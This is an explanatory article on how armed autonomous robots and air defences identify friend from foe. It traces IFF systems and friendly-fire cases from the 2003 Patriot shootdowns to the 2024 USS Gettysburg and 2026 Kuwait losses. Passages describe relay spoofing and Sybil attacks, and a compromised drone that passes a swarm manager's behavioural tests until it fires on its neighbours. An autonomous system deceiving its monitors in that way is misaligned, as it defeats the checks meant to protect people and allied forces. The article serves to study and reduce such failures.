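# Armed autonomous robots that cannot reliably identify one another

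## What an armed robot needs to know about another robot

Armed autonomous robots are ground vehicles, boats and aircraft that carry weapons and can move or fight for part of a mission without a person steering them. "Autonomous weapon" is a narrower term for a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action after someone activates it. Many armed robots are not autonomous weapons in this sense because their operators follow a rule of human release, which requires a person to approve each shot.

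Armed robots working in the same area are possible targets for one another. A mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces is called friendly fire, or fratricide in military writing. In the Persian Gulf War of 1991, it caused 35 of 148 American combat deaths, about 24 percent. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress, drew on casualty surveys from the Second World War and Vietnam to argue that 15 to 20 percent may be normal, rather than the 2 percent that military writers usually quoted. Soldiers made these mistakes despite having eyes, radios and training, whereas a robot that fires without human release has only its sensors, its radio and the rules its designers wrote beforehand.

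Suppose two armed patrol robots guarding a depot meet at a gate at night, while their radio link is down and the control room cannot reach either of them. Robot A's camera picks up a tracked vehicle with a gun mount, 80 metres away and turning towards A. The vehicle is robot B, a peer (another robot of the same fleet or the same side). Before A's software can safely treat B as harmless, it has to establish B's identity (whether B belongs to the same side), its state (its position, faults, software and current task) and its intent (what B will do next, given its orders and its software).

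Answering one of these questions correctly does not answer the others. B may belong to the depot but have a navigation fault that makes its estimated position wrong by 200 metres, so its software classifies A as an intruder. B may be working perfectly but following an hour-old order to clear the gate of all vehicles. Or B may be compromised, meaning that an attacker controls it while it still holds valid credentials. Rogue behaviour is the broader term for any action outside a robot's orders, whether it comes from a fault, an attacker or the robot's own software. Clearing the gate would destroy A, but it would not be rogue behaviour because B would be following its orders.

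Militaries have worked on identity for almost ninety years. The tools that came out of that work give little help with state or intent.

### From challenge to decision

In an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, one party sends a challenge and a friendly party's transponder, a radio set that answers automatically, sends back a valid reply. Radar made IFF necessary because operators could now detect an aircraft at night or through cloud but could not tell whose it was. In 1937 British engineers ran an antenna wire along the fuselage of a few test aircraft and put a switch in the middle. Opening and closing the switch made the radar echo grow and shrink in a set pattern. This worked for single aircraft, but in a group the unsynchronised switches would have produced a jumble, according to *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a chapter of the congressional study. Two years later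 the US Navy tried a similar idea with rotating metal rods on a destroyer, but any enemy could have copied it.

Engineers then turned to transponders, including the Mark III, which became the standard Allied set of the Second World War. The Mark III would answer enemy signals as well as friendly ones. In January 1944, decrypted German messages showed that German forces were tracking Allied bombers at twice the normal radar range by triggering their IFF sets. The security engineer Ross Anderson describes this in his textbook chapter *Protocols* (2020). Work on an encrypted challenge began in 1954 and led to Mode 4 of the Mark XII system, which US aircraft and ships carried for decades.

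An exchange in Mode 4 starts when the interrogator, a transmitter that points the same way as the radar, sends a challenge towards the contact at 1.03 gigahertz. The challenge consists of four pulses to synchronise the clocks, then up to 32 pulses of encrypted data. The transponder on the other aircraft checks the data and stays silent if they are wrong, so an enemy cannot use the trick of 1944 to make it reply. If the data are right, it sends three pulses at 1.09 gigahertz after one of 16 possible delays. The reply goes out in all directions, and the interrogator uses the direction of the radar beam to match it to a contact. The operator's screen then marks that contact as friendly, and the operator, or a program, applies a firing rule.

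In Anderson's notation for such protocols, the challenger sends N, a number that it will never use again. The responder, B, returns {B, N}K, which is its name and that number encrypted under a secret key K that both sides hold. The challenger decrypts the reply and checks that it contains the N it just sent. A recording of an earlier reply fails this check because it contains an old number. The exchange provides authentication, which is proof that a message comes from the holder of a given secret key.

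Identification then depends on the keys. Mode 4 changes its code once a day and its successor, Mode 5, every few seconds, according to Asia Times, which drew on the manufacturer Raytheon. Someone has to deliver new key material to every machine and keep it out of enemy hands. In the early 1990s, some US Army air defence units in Europe complained that this work stifled their training with IFF. Interrogators are also more complex and expensive than transponders, so many aircraft carried only a transponder and could identify themselves but not check others. Two patrol robots that might shoot at each other would each need both devices.

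### What silence means

A correct reply is positive evidence of a friend, but as another chapter of the study, *Avoiding Fratricide*, explains, a missing reply is not positive evidence of an enemy. The system therefore sorts contacts into friends and unknowns. A friendly machine may fail to reply because its transponder is broken, or because it missed the last change of key and so rejects a valid challenge. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats using Radars* (2022) adds jamming and transponders that are switched off. Several pilots told the congressional researchers that over Vietnam they deliberately switched off their Mark XII transponders on entering enemy airspace, because they feared a stray query would give them away. A neutral vehicle may carry no transponder at all, and on the challenger's screen all of these contacts look the same as an enemy.

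The risk of hitting a friend by firing on contacts that don't answer a challenge depends heavily on what share of all contacts are friendly. In a hypothetical case, a robot meets 100 contacts, 90 of them friendly, and 98 percent of friends but no enemies answer its challenge. On average, 1.8 friends and 10 enemies stay silent, so about 15 percent of the silent contacts are friendly. If 99 of the 100 are friendly and the equipment is the same, an average of 1.98 friends and one enemy stay silent, and the friendly share rises to about 66 percent. When no enemy answers, the friendly share of the silent contacts is f(1 − r) / (f(1 − r) + 1 − f), where f is the share of friends among all contacts and r is the share of friends that answer.

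| Friends among 100 contacts | Friends that answer | Silent friends | Silent enemies | Friendly share of silent contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 98% | 1.8 | 10 | 15% |
| 99 | 98% | 1.98 | 1 | 66% |
| 90 | 90% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 90 | 0% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

The congressional study *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* had reached the same conclusion without the arithmetic. In a war where the United States dominates the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly, and its failure to answer will probably not justify shooting at it. This applies even more strongly at a depot far from any front, where nearly everything that moves belongs to the depot.

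The bottom row describes the two patrol robots if whatever broke their radio link also blocks the identification signal. No friend can answer, so silence does not help distinguish friends from other contacts, and the friendly share of silent contacts equals the friendly share of all contacts. A fleet can reach that row suddenly through a common-cause fault, a single flaw that makes many units fail together. The average reply rate of 98 percent obscures this risk because it suggests that robots fail one at a time. If a software update corrupts every robot's key store, for example, the reply rate falls from 98 percent to zero, and a firing rule that was tolerable before the update would direct each robot to fire on all the others.

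Sensors can supply evidence about a contact that does not identify itself. A camera may recognise its hull, or a radar may recognise the characteristic echo of its engine. This worked well while NATO and the Warsaw Pact each had their own equipment, but less well in the Gulf War, when Syrian forces in the coalition used the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and France and Iraq flew the same French-made aircraft. Small drones are even harder to tell apart because both sides may buy the same model. *SoK* (2019), a survey of drone security, points out that a broadcast radio identity cannot separate friend from foe when the two drones are identical. Position reports do not settle the question either, because the drones may fly centimetres apart, while satellite positioning has an average error of about 4.5 metres under open sky.

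### What a valid reply proves

Spoofing means imitating a friendly signal or marking. Encryption stops an enemy from making up a reply or replaying an old one, but not from relaying a genuine reply from a friend.

The best-known account of such a relay comes from a South African air force officer, who told it to Anderson. He said that in the late 1980s, Cuban MiG fighters waited over southern Angola until South African bombers were attacking a target there. The MiGs then flew openly towards the South African air defences, which challenged them. The MiGs relayed each challenge to Angolan ground stations, which beamed it at one of the South African bombers. The bomber's transponder answered correctly, its answer returned by the same route, and the defences let the MiGs through to bomb a camp in Namibia. The story may well be untrue. A former officer of South Africa's communications security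 agency told Anderson that the country's IFF did not yet use cryptography, and that crews always switched it off over enemy territory. Others told him that similar tricks had mattered in Korea, Vietnam and the Middle East. The method does work, and car thieves use a version of it every day. One relay by the front door picks up the signal from the key inside the house and sends it to another relay by the car, and the car unlocks.

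A related trick matters more for robots, because it arises when two parties have to identify each other and each carries both an interrogator and a transponder. When a fighter challenges an enemy bomber, the bomber sends the same challenge to the fighter's wingman and returns the answer from the wingman's equipment as its own. Putting the responder's name inside the encrypted reply exposes the trick, because the fighter then receives a reply bearing its wingman's name from the bomber's position.

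Timing the reply helps a robot detect relays, because any detour lengthens the signal's trip. Radio signals travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so a challenge to a robot 150 metres away and the reply spend a total of one microsecond in the air. New car keys use ultra-wideband radio to measure distance to within 10 centimetres at up to 150 metres. Mark XII equipment also uses direction and signal travel time to make relays difficult.

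If all of this works, according to Anderson, the challenger learns only that someone who holds the key K is within a certain distance. To conclude that a particular friendly aircraft is there, one must also assume that every copy of K sits in secure equipment that operates properly. A compromised robot breaks that assumption, but it still passes as a friend because its transponder works and its key is valid. For robots A and B at the gate, a perfect exchange of challenge and reply would establish that B holds the depot's key, but not whether B has a navigation fault or what it has orders to do about vehicles at the gate.

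Remote attestation is a separate check in which one device proves to another what software it is running. Typically, a protected part of the device computes a digital fingerprint of the installed program and signs it with a key that the program cannot read. The other device then compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. This covers only part of a robot's state, because an approved program may still contain errors and its fingerprint may not reveal orders loaded later. *Security, Privacy and Safety Evaluation of Dynamic and Static Fleets of Drones* (2017) listed attestation for groups of drones as an open problem, along with finding a "mole" in the swarm and removing members that leave in flight.

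Two terms from computer science describe what a hostile member can do inside a group. A Byzantine robot may send any message or act in any way, including deceptively. It can tell one neighbour that it is at the gate and another that it is at the fence. Designers who plan for Byzantine members do not have to guess which fault or attack will occur, though any group can tolerate only a limited number of such members. In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many members. If three real robots vote on whether a vehicle is hostile and an attacker adds four invented ones, the attacker has the majority. Including names in encrypted replies does not prevent this if the whole fleet shares one key, because anyone who holds that key can encrypt any name. Giving each robot its own key makes the attack much harder but multiplies the work of distributing keys.

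Behaviour is another source of evidence. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) describes a scheme in which a swarm manager mixes real tasks with small tests, such as an order to fly quickly to a certain spot. The manager measures how late the drone arrives and how far from the spot, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the drone is an insider working for an enemy. The scheme's acknowledged weakness is an insider that behaves well for a while. If it passes the tests as often as a loyal drone would, the estimate does not change. The scheme therefore pools trust evaluations from across the swarm. This may catch a drone that flies badly or drops messages, but it is less effective against one that performs every task properly until it fires on its neighbours. The manager also could not set tests if the radio link were down.

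### Firing on a friend and sparing an enemy

A robot that must act on such evidence can mistakenly fire on a friend or spare an enemy. Which error is worse depends on the situation, and *Avoiding Fratricide* gives two examples. Fighters that defend an aircraft carrier during hostilities assume that an approaching aircraft is hostile unless it can show that it is friendly or at least not a threat, because a single attacker that gets through can disable the ship. Fighters that defend a wide area with several layers of defence behind them assume the opposite, because an intruder they let pass will meet the next layer, whereas a friend they shoot down is lost.

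Let p be the probability that a contact is an enemy, F the harm of firing on a friend and E the harm of sparing an enemy. Firing does less expected harm than holding fire when p × E is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is greater than F / (F + E). If hitting a friend is four times as bad as sparing an enemy, the threshold is 80 percent. In the top row of the table, a silent contact has an 85 percent probability of being an enemy, so the robot fires. In the second row the probability is 34 percent, so the robot holds its fire, although the transponders and the rule are the same. If the robot is instead in the position of the carrier's defenders, and sparing an enemy is twenty times as bad as hitting a friend, the threshold drops to about 5 percent. The robot then fires in both of those cases and in the bottom row, where nine out of ten contacts are friends.

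A stricter rule for firing hits fewer friends but spares more enemies. In the earlier example, 1.8 friends and 10 enemies stay silent, and a robot that fires on all of them hits 1.8 friends and spares no enemies. If the robot must also hold fire whenever its camera recognises the fleet's own model, the result depends on the camera. One that recognises 90 percent of friends, but also 20 percent of enemies because they have bought the same model, leads the robot to hit 0.18 friends and spare two enemies. If the robot never fires on silence alone, it hits no friends and spares all ten enemies. A better camera could reduce both errors at once, which no change of rule can do. The Office of Technology Assessment considered eliminating friendly fire an unrealistic and probably harmful goal, because as rules tighten, total losses first fall and then rise again once the spared enemies do more damage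 than the avoided mistakes would have. It presented this as a general curve without measured values. A possible example from the Gulf War is disputed. Some alleged that overly strict identification rules spared an Iraqi fighter that later shot down a US Navy jet, but the Pentagon believed that a ground-launched missile shot the jet down.

The study observes that ground troops tend to treat an unknown vehicle as hostile because the tank that shoots first usually wins, and a crew that hesitates may die. A robot has no crew, so its designers could set a higher threshold for firing and accept the loss of some robots, at least where the robot is not protecting people nearby. The study also notes that human eyes and common sense already prevent most friendly fire, so an identification system that is 90 percent reliable is adequate as a last check but would be disastrous as a substitute for them.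 A robot that fires without human approval uses the system as a substitute unless its own sensors can do what the soldier's eyes did.

### Autonomous weapons in use by late 2026

A search of general news in early October 2026 found no confirmed public case of one autonomous weapon destroying another without a human decision, but the search was too brief to rule one out. In a similar case, Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003, but those batteries had human crews.

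Part of the explanation may be that few weapons in use choose their own targets. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) describes several degrees of autonomy in that war. In November 2025, a Ukrainian drone lost contact with its operator and guided itself into a probable Russian tank that the operator had already selected. In a July 2026 strike that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Russian operators chose a gas station as the target area and the software picked the exact point to hit. The Russian V2U can reportedly select and attack targets with no operator after launch, and those that Ukraine recovered in late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment that would suggest an operator's control. Drones with such functions make up only a small percentage of the millions that both sides have used.

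Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy* reports that Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told a webinar that the technology for flying with little or no human intervention still falls short of its promise. Tests have gone beyond what is common at the front. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes a test in Sweden in January 2026 in which a small drone found several objects on a snow-covered range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the limits of the mission, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, also finds its own targets, attacking radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch.

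If one of these weapons destroyed another on its own side, outsiders might never learn of it. The count of friendly fire in the Gulf War was high partly because hits by American tanks were easy to identify. Only American tanks fired depleted-uranium shells, which leave a distinctive trace, so a quick test of a wreck showed whether one had hit it. A one-way drone that carries no radio and explodes on its target leaves no record of a command to fire, and if both sides fly the same model, the fragments may not show which side launched it.

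## Air defences that shot down friendly aircraft, from Patriot in 2003 to Kuwait in 2026

When an air defence unit destroys a crewed aircraft of its own side, investigators usually have far more evidence than the fragments of a small drone would give them. They can interview the people who fired, study the recordings and examine the wreck. British and American inquiries did this after the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and the US Navy did it after one of its cruisers shot down a fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024. The loss of three American fighters over Kuwait in March 2026 is harder to judge, because the official explanation is still incomplete and press reports suggest that a pilot, rather than a missile battery, shot them down.

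All of these weapons had human crews, but the crews in Iraq and on the cruiser saw the aircraft they fired at only as marks on a screen. A robot that fires without human approval would have to work from the same kind of data.

### The Tornado that did not answer

The Patriot is an American ground-based missile defence system. Each battery has a radar, launchers and a control station, where a small crew works with a computer that tracks and classifies what the radar detects. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that the Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. A battery could, however, defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

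In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait as the second aircraft of a pair. The pilot had just begun his descent and was slightly below 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit the jet, killing him and his navigator instantly.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises an RAF board of inquiry's findings about what happened in the Patriot battery. The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the system began to track the Tornado. The computer compared the track with stored criteria for hostile missiles, which included the flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply. The descending Tornado met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the screen showed one coming directly towards the battery. The battery challenged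 the track and received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules of engagement for self-defence allowed.

The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

The crew appeared to have two signs of a threat, the missile symbol and the missing transponder reply. But the computer had already used the missing reply to choose the symbol, so a single dead transponder could produce both signs. The board concluded that a valid Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

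The IFF transponder on Tornado ZG710 had almost certainly failed. Ground crew found its Mode 4 working when they tested it before engine start, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. But the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any challenge during the mission. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, and the board ruled out the possibility that he had turned the transponder off. It considered a power supply failure the most likely cause, and some such failures gave no warning in the cockpit. Aircraft returning without IFF had a procedure to follow, but a crew could use it only if they knew their IFF had failed.

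Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as another contributory factor. The codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in Mode 1, and a power failure affecting the whole set would have prevented that.

The board also listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a factor, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that a computer fired the missile. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew contacted their battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. This may have been why they had trouble getting the Mode 1 codes, and it certainly left them without a wider picture of the airspace. The board believed that with that picture they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose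 IFF had failed.

The board's summary describes the soldiers as fully trained, although The Register (2004) quoted a description of them as "inexperienced US troops". The board criticised the content of their training. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training concentrated on generic threats and did not prepare crews to identify false alarms.

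### A Navy fighter and a bombed radar

On 2 April 2003, Patriot fire destroyed a US Navy F/A-18C that was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to the Defense Science Board, the two aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down were misclassified, one as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a tactical ballistic missile. The Tornado was the one classified as an anti-radiation missile, so White's jet was presumably the one classified as a ballistic missile. The full report is classified, and the public summary does not explain how the fighter came to look like a ballistic missile or what the crew knew when the battery fired.

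In a third incident, the pilot of a US fighter attacked a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter and that the pilot responded by bombing a radar. The task force recorded no deaths from the attack.

The bombed radar is the closest of the 2003 incidents to a meeting of two armed robots, because each side could have killed the other. When a radar tracks an aircraft as a target, the pilot has a reason to think the radar is hostile. If the pilot then turns to attack, the battery crew's mistaken suspicion starts to look correct. Two patrol robots could turn weak evidence of hostility into stronger evidence in the same way, with each treating the other's defensive move as a sign of attack, even if neither had a fault. One way to reduce the danger is to let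 a robot observe an unknown machine without aiming at it, so that checking does not look like preparing to fire.

The task force did not claim to know the exact cause of each incident, because the data were often insufficient, but it identified three general shortfalls. First, Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the members were puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Second, Patriot batteries, Aegis ships and AWACS radar aircraft did not share a common picture of the sky, although people tended to assume that they did, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software, which would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war.

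Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Some 60 batteries could each observe many of those flights, often more than once, so the task force estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. With that many observations, even a very rare error would lead to some shootdowns. The two losses amount to only about one in 20,500 sorties, but they account for two of the eleven targets that Patriot engaged, according to the summary.

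### What a person at the console could have corrected

The Tornado's two crew members died even though a person had to decide to fire. That decision was a poor safeguard because the Patriot crew had almost nothing except the computer's own data to check its identification against.

The crew could have checked the track by waiting. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the Tornado's flight path would have changed if they had delayed firing, and the system would probably have reclassified it. If the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, though, waiting could have let it destroy the radar and perhaps kill the crew. Tighter rules of engagement could have set how much of the minute to use before firing, but the existing rules let the crew fire once the track had met the criteria.

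A second person with better information might also have prevented the launch. The crew could in principle have relayed a question through the neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links to battalion headquarters, and received information that no one in the control station had. Whether an answer would have come within a minute is unknown. The Tornado was also following the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem, so soldiers with those procedures in front of them could have checked the track against them without relying on the transponder.

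The Patriot crew could not correct other faults once the symbol appeared on their console. They could not repair the Tornado's power supply, and planners had already written return routes that did not allow for the positions of the batteries and the reach of their missiles. The commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange a challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning work for every type of IFF failure. Both measures would warn aircrew that they could not be identified while there was still time to act. An armed robot also needs to detect when its own transponder has failed, so that it can stop or keep away from its peers. Otherwise it will go on approaching them.

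Over-trust in automated classification means trusting a computer's label more than its accuracy in the current situation justifies. This can happen even if the label is generally reliable. Suppose a computer recognises every missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. In an exercise with 90 missiles and 100 friendly flights, it will give 90 correct alarms and on average 0.01 false ones, so a crew that always believes it will hardly ever be wrong. With nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, it will give nine correct alarms and about four false ones. Nearly a third of its alarms will then be for friendly flights, even though the software and its error rate are the same. A crew that learned to trust the alarm in exercises would have no obvious reason to stop trusting it.

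For this reason, adding a person to approve each shot does not necessarily add a second judgement. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame for the loss of ZG710, which fairly reflects the board's list of eight contributory factors. But several of those factors left the crew with no evidence that the symbol on the screen was wrong.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

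The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg had more information and more people than the Patriot battery but still fired on their own side. The ship was responsible for air defence for the group around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which was fighting the Houthi movement in Yemen. Its Aegis combat system connects the ship's sensors, computers and weapons and automates much of the tracking of aircraft and missiles.

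Early on 22 December 2024, Red Sea time, Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at two F/A-18F Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier. The crew of the first saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The other pilot lit his afterburners, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind his jet, which landed safely. The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* take these details from the Navy's 152-page command investigation, released with heavy redactions in December 2025.

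The problems began well before the launch. Gettysburg had sailed with the rest of the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and it took no part in planning that day's strike on Yemen. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised Gettysburg's captain so much that he called his superiors. Link 16, the data network on which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities, was down for about three hours that evening.

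The ship's IFF equipment had also been failing from time to time. Sailors described old replies that stayed on the screen, Mode 5 replies that did not appear, and replies that did not match the tracks from the network the group's ships use to combine radar data. Later that night, Gettysburg had to reduce its radar coverage so its helicopter could land, and the coverage stayed reduced until shortly before the missile launches. The radar aircraft overhead also had problems. Observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. When the Super Hornets appeared, they were tagged "unknown" rather than "friendly", and the crew mistook them for cruise missiles.

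The War Zone reported that the people on watch did not know the IFF system was malfunctioning. The missing friendly label therefore seemed much more informative than it was. According to Air Force Times, the investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that they also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Unlike the Patriot crew in 2003, who trusted a label that the computer had attached to a track, the crew of Gettysburg wrongly trusted that the computer would have attached a friendly label if one belonged there.

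A Navy officer told reporters that the software problem with IFF existed "across the board", not only on cruisers. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident. Ships sharing this fault could all have failed to recognise the same aircraft as friendly, so their agreement would have been weak evidence that it was an enemy.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* in early 2025, before the Navy published its findings. He writes that Gettysburg's missile system automatically sends a Mode 5 challenge before any launch and will not fire at a target that gives a valid reply. Unnamed sources told him that one operator had received a valid reply from the jet earlier, but that the ship lost the track while its radar coverage was reduced and then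 detected the jet again as an incoming missile. They also said that another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, but the message got stuck in the computer. The published findings support the general picture of IFF and software faults, but press accounts of them do not confirm these specific events.

If Eyer is right, the ship had an automatic safeguard against this mistake, and it failed without any sign. A lock that blocks fire only when a friendly reply arrives will allow fire whenever replies cannot get through. A designer could instead keep the weapon locked unless its IFF has recently passed a test with a known friend. But then a broken IFF set, or an enemy who jams it, could stop the ship from defending itself.

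People had several chances to intervene. A lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy missile. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." But for almost five minutes after the first report, the officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire, according to Air Force Times. The investigators concluded that watchstanders across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident" (Task & Purpose, *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, 2025). They also thought the admiral in charge should have prevented the shot at the second jet.

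The investigators found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given everything he could have known, including the poor condition of his equipment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives only human explanations: too little training together, too little pressure from colleagues to correct mistakes, and poor cohesion in the group. It omits the IFF and Link 16 failures they described. The captain left the ship in January 2025, and Eyer maintains that the Navy did not remove him for cause.

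Operators can misread a display because of their own expectations as well as faults in the data. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, which had an earlier version of Aegis, destroyed an Iranian airliner and killed everyone on board. A naval analyst told the American Homefront Project (2025) that the people watching the display thought they saw an F-14 fighter descending to attack the ship.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

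Shortly after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026 (11:03 p.m. on 1 March, US Eastern time), three US Air Force F-15E Strike Eagles went down over Kuwait during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, said Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, and that the cause was under investigation.

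Kuwait has ground-based Patriot missiles, and New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* considered the possibility that a Patriot had made the mistake. It found this puzzling because Patriot's software is supposed to recognise allied jets, and a ballistic missile looks quite different from an F-15 to military sensors. But a Patriot apparently mistook White's fighter for a ballistic missile in 2003, so that difference would not rule out a Patriot error in Kuwait.

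Within days, however, sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they believed the missiles had come from one or more Kuwaiti fighters. The Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have launched three missiles, one at each jet, while responding to air activity as Iranian drones reportedly entered Kuwaiti airspace. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* describes both reports and points out that the first official statements had not said whether the missiles came from the ground or from an aircraft. A Kuwaiti fighter is part of Kuwait's air defences, so the press reports do not strictly contradict CENTCOM.

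They are also unconfirmed. According to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report, the Journal relied on three people who knew of the investigation's first findings, and Reuters could not independently verify the story. More than six months later, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* (2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service attributed three of the campaign's four F-15E losses to friendly fire. It also said that specialists' analysis of images indicated that a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the jets. But public information still did not fully explain why the jets had been mistaken for enemies.

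The pilot explanation is therefore the best supported, though it is not an official finding. If it is correct, a human pilot misidentified the jets and chose to fire, so requiring a human to approve weapon release would not have prevented the loss. One mistaken belief about the formation could have led the pilot to shoot down all three jets, just as Gettysburg's watch applied the same mistake to two aircraft in about a minute. Approving each shot separately gives little protection when the person approving them has already decided that the whole group is hostile.

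Even then, computers may have contributed to the error. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), a Romanian report relaying the Journal's story at third hand, says that Kuwaiti forces on high alert declared the F-15Es hostile when they appeared on radar. If that is accurate, the pilot may have acted on an identification from a controller or a computer on the ground. It is also unclear whether anyone challenged the F-15Es by IFF and, if so, what response they received.

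### How much the machines decided

| Aircraft | What led to the mistaken identity | State of IFF | Who fired | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, March 2003 | Patriot computer classed it as an anti-radiation missile | Fault in the aircraft; battery lacked Mode 1 codes | Battery crew, with about a minute to decide | 2 |
| F/A-18C, April 2003 | Patriot system apparently classed it as a ballistic missile | Mode 4 performed poorly across the war; details of this case not public | Patriot battery; crew's role not public | 1 |
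| F/A-18F, December 2024 | Watch team on an Aegis ship took an "unknown" track for a cruise missile | Intermittent faults on the ship, unknown to the watch | Ship's crew, on the captain's decision | 0 |
| Three F-15Es, March 2026 | Not public | Not public | Reportedly one Kuwaiti pilot, unconfirmed | 0 |

Automation went furthest in the Patriot batteries, where the computer classified aircraft as hostile. On Gettysburg, the computer supplied a faulty picture that people interpreted, and over Kuwait automation may have played only a small part. The four rows cannot show whether automation makes friendly fire more or less common, because they include only engagements that went wrong. A fair comparison would need the number of friendly aircraft that crews and computers correctly left alone under similar conditions. The losses over Kuwait count against the claim that automation is the main reason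 for friendly fire, since they show how much damage one person may be able to do with an ordinary fighter.

The Tornado is the most instructive case for autonomous robots. If the battery had had no crew and its computer had fired when its criteria were met, the Tornado would still have been shot down, perhaps a little sooner. The soldiers had the authority to stop the launch but little information that the computer lacked. Some of the missing safeguards do not require a person. Designers could make an unsupervised robot delay firing for as long as the danger to people allows, check its own IFF regularly, and require a second piece of evidence that does not depend on the transponder.

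The human role on Gettysburg would be harder to replace with software. The best evidence there came from a voice on the radio and from colleagues who knew where the jets were, rather than from the normal displays. A robot can accept a "hold fire" signal, but it has to authenticate it, or an enemy will learn to send it too. A friendly robot whose keys are out of date may then be unable to stop its own side from attacking it. Human watchstanders could have believed a desperate voice without a key, although that night no order came in time.

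### The case for automated defence

Defenders of automation can reply that incoming missiles leave people too little time, and that a ship or battery that waits for certainty may not survive. A missile travelling at 1,000 metres a second covers 60 kilometres in the one minute the Patriot crew had, and 300 kilometres in the five minutes the Truman group went without ordering a ceasefire. Houthi fire had sometimes left sailors only seconds to decide, according to Fortune (2024), and the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023.

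The strongest figures in Patriot's favour come from the same Defense Science Board inquiry that criticised it. Patriot fired interceptors at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it protected. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. It called the missile defence a substantial success, a judgement that is more convincing because the board had good reason to look for failures.

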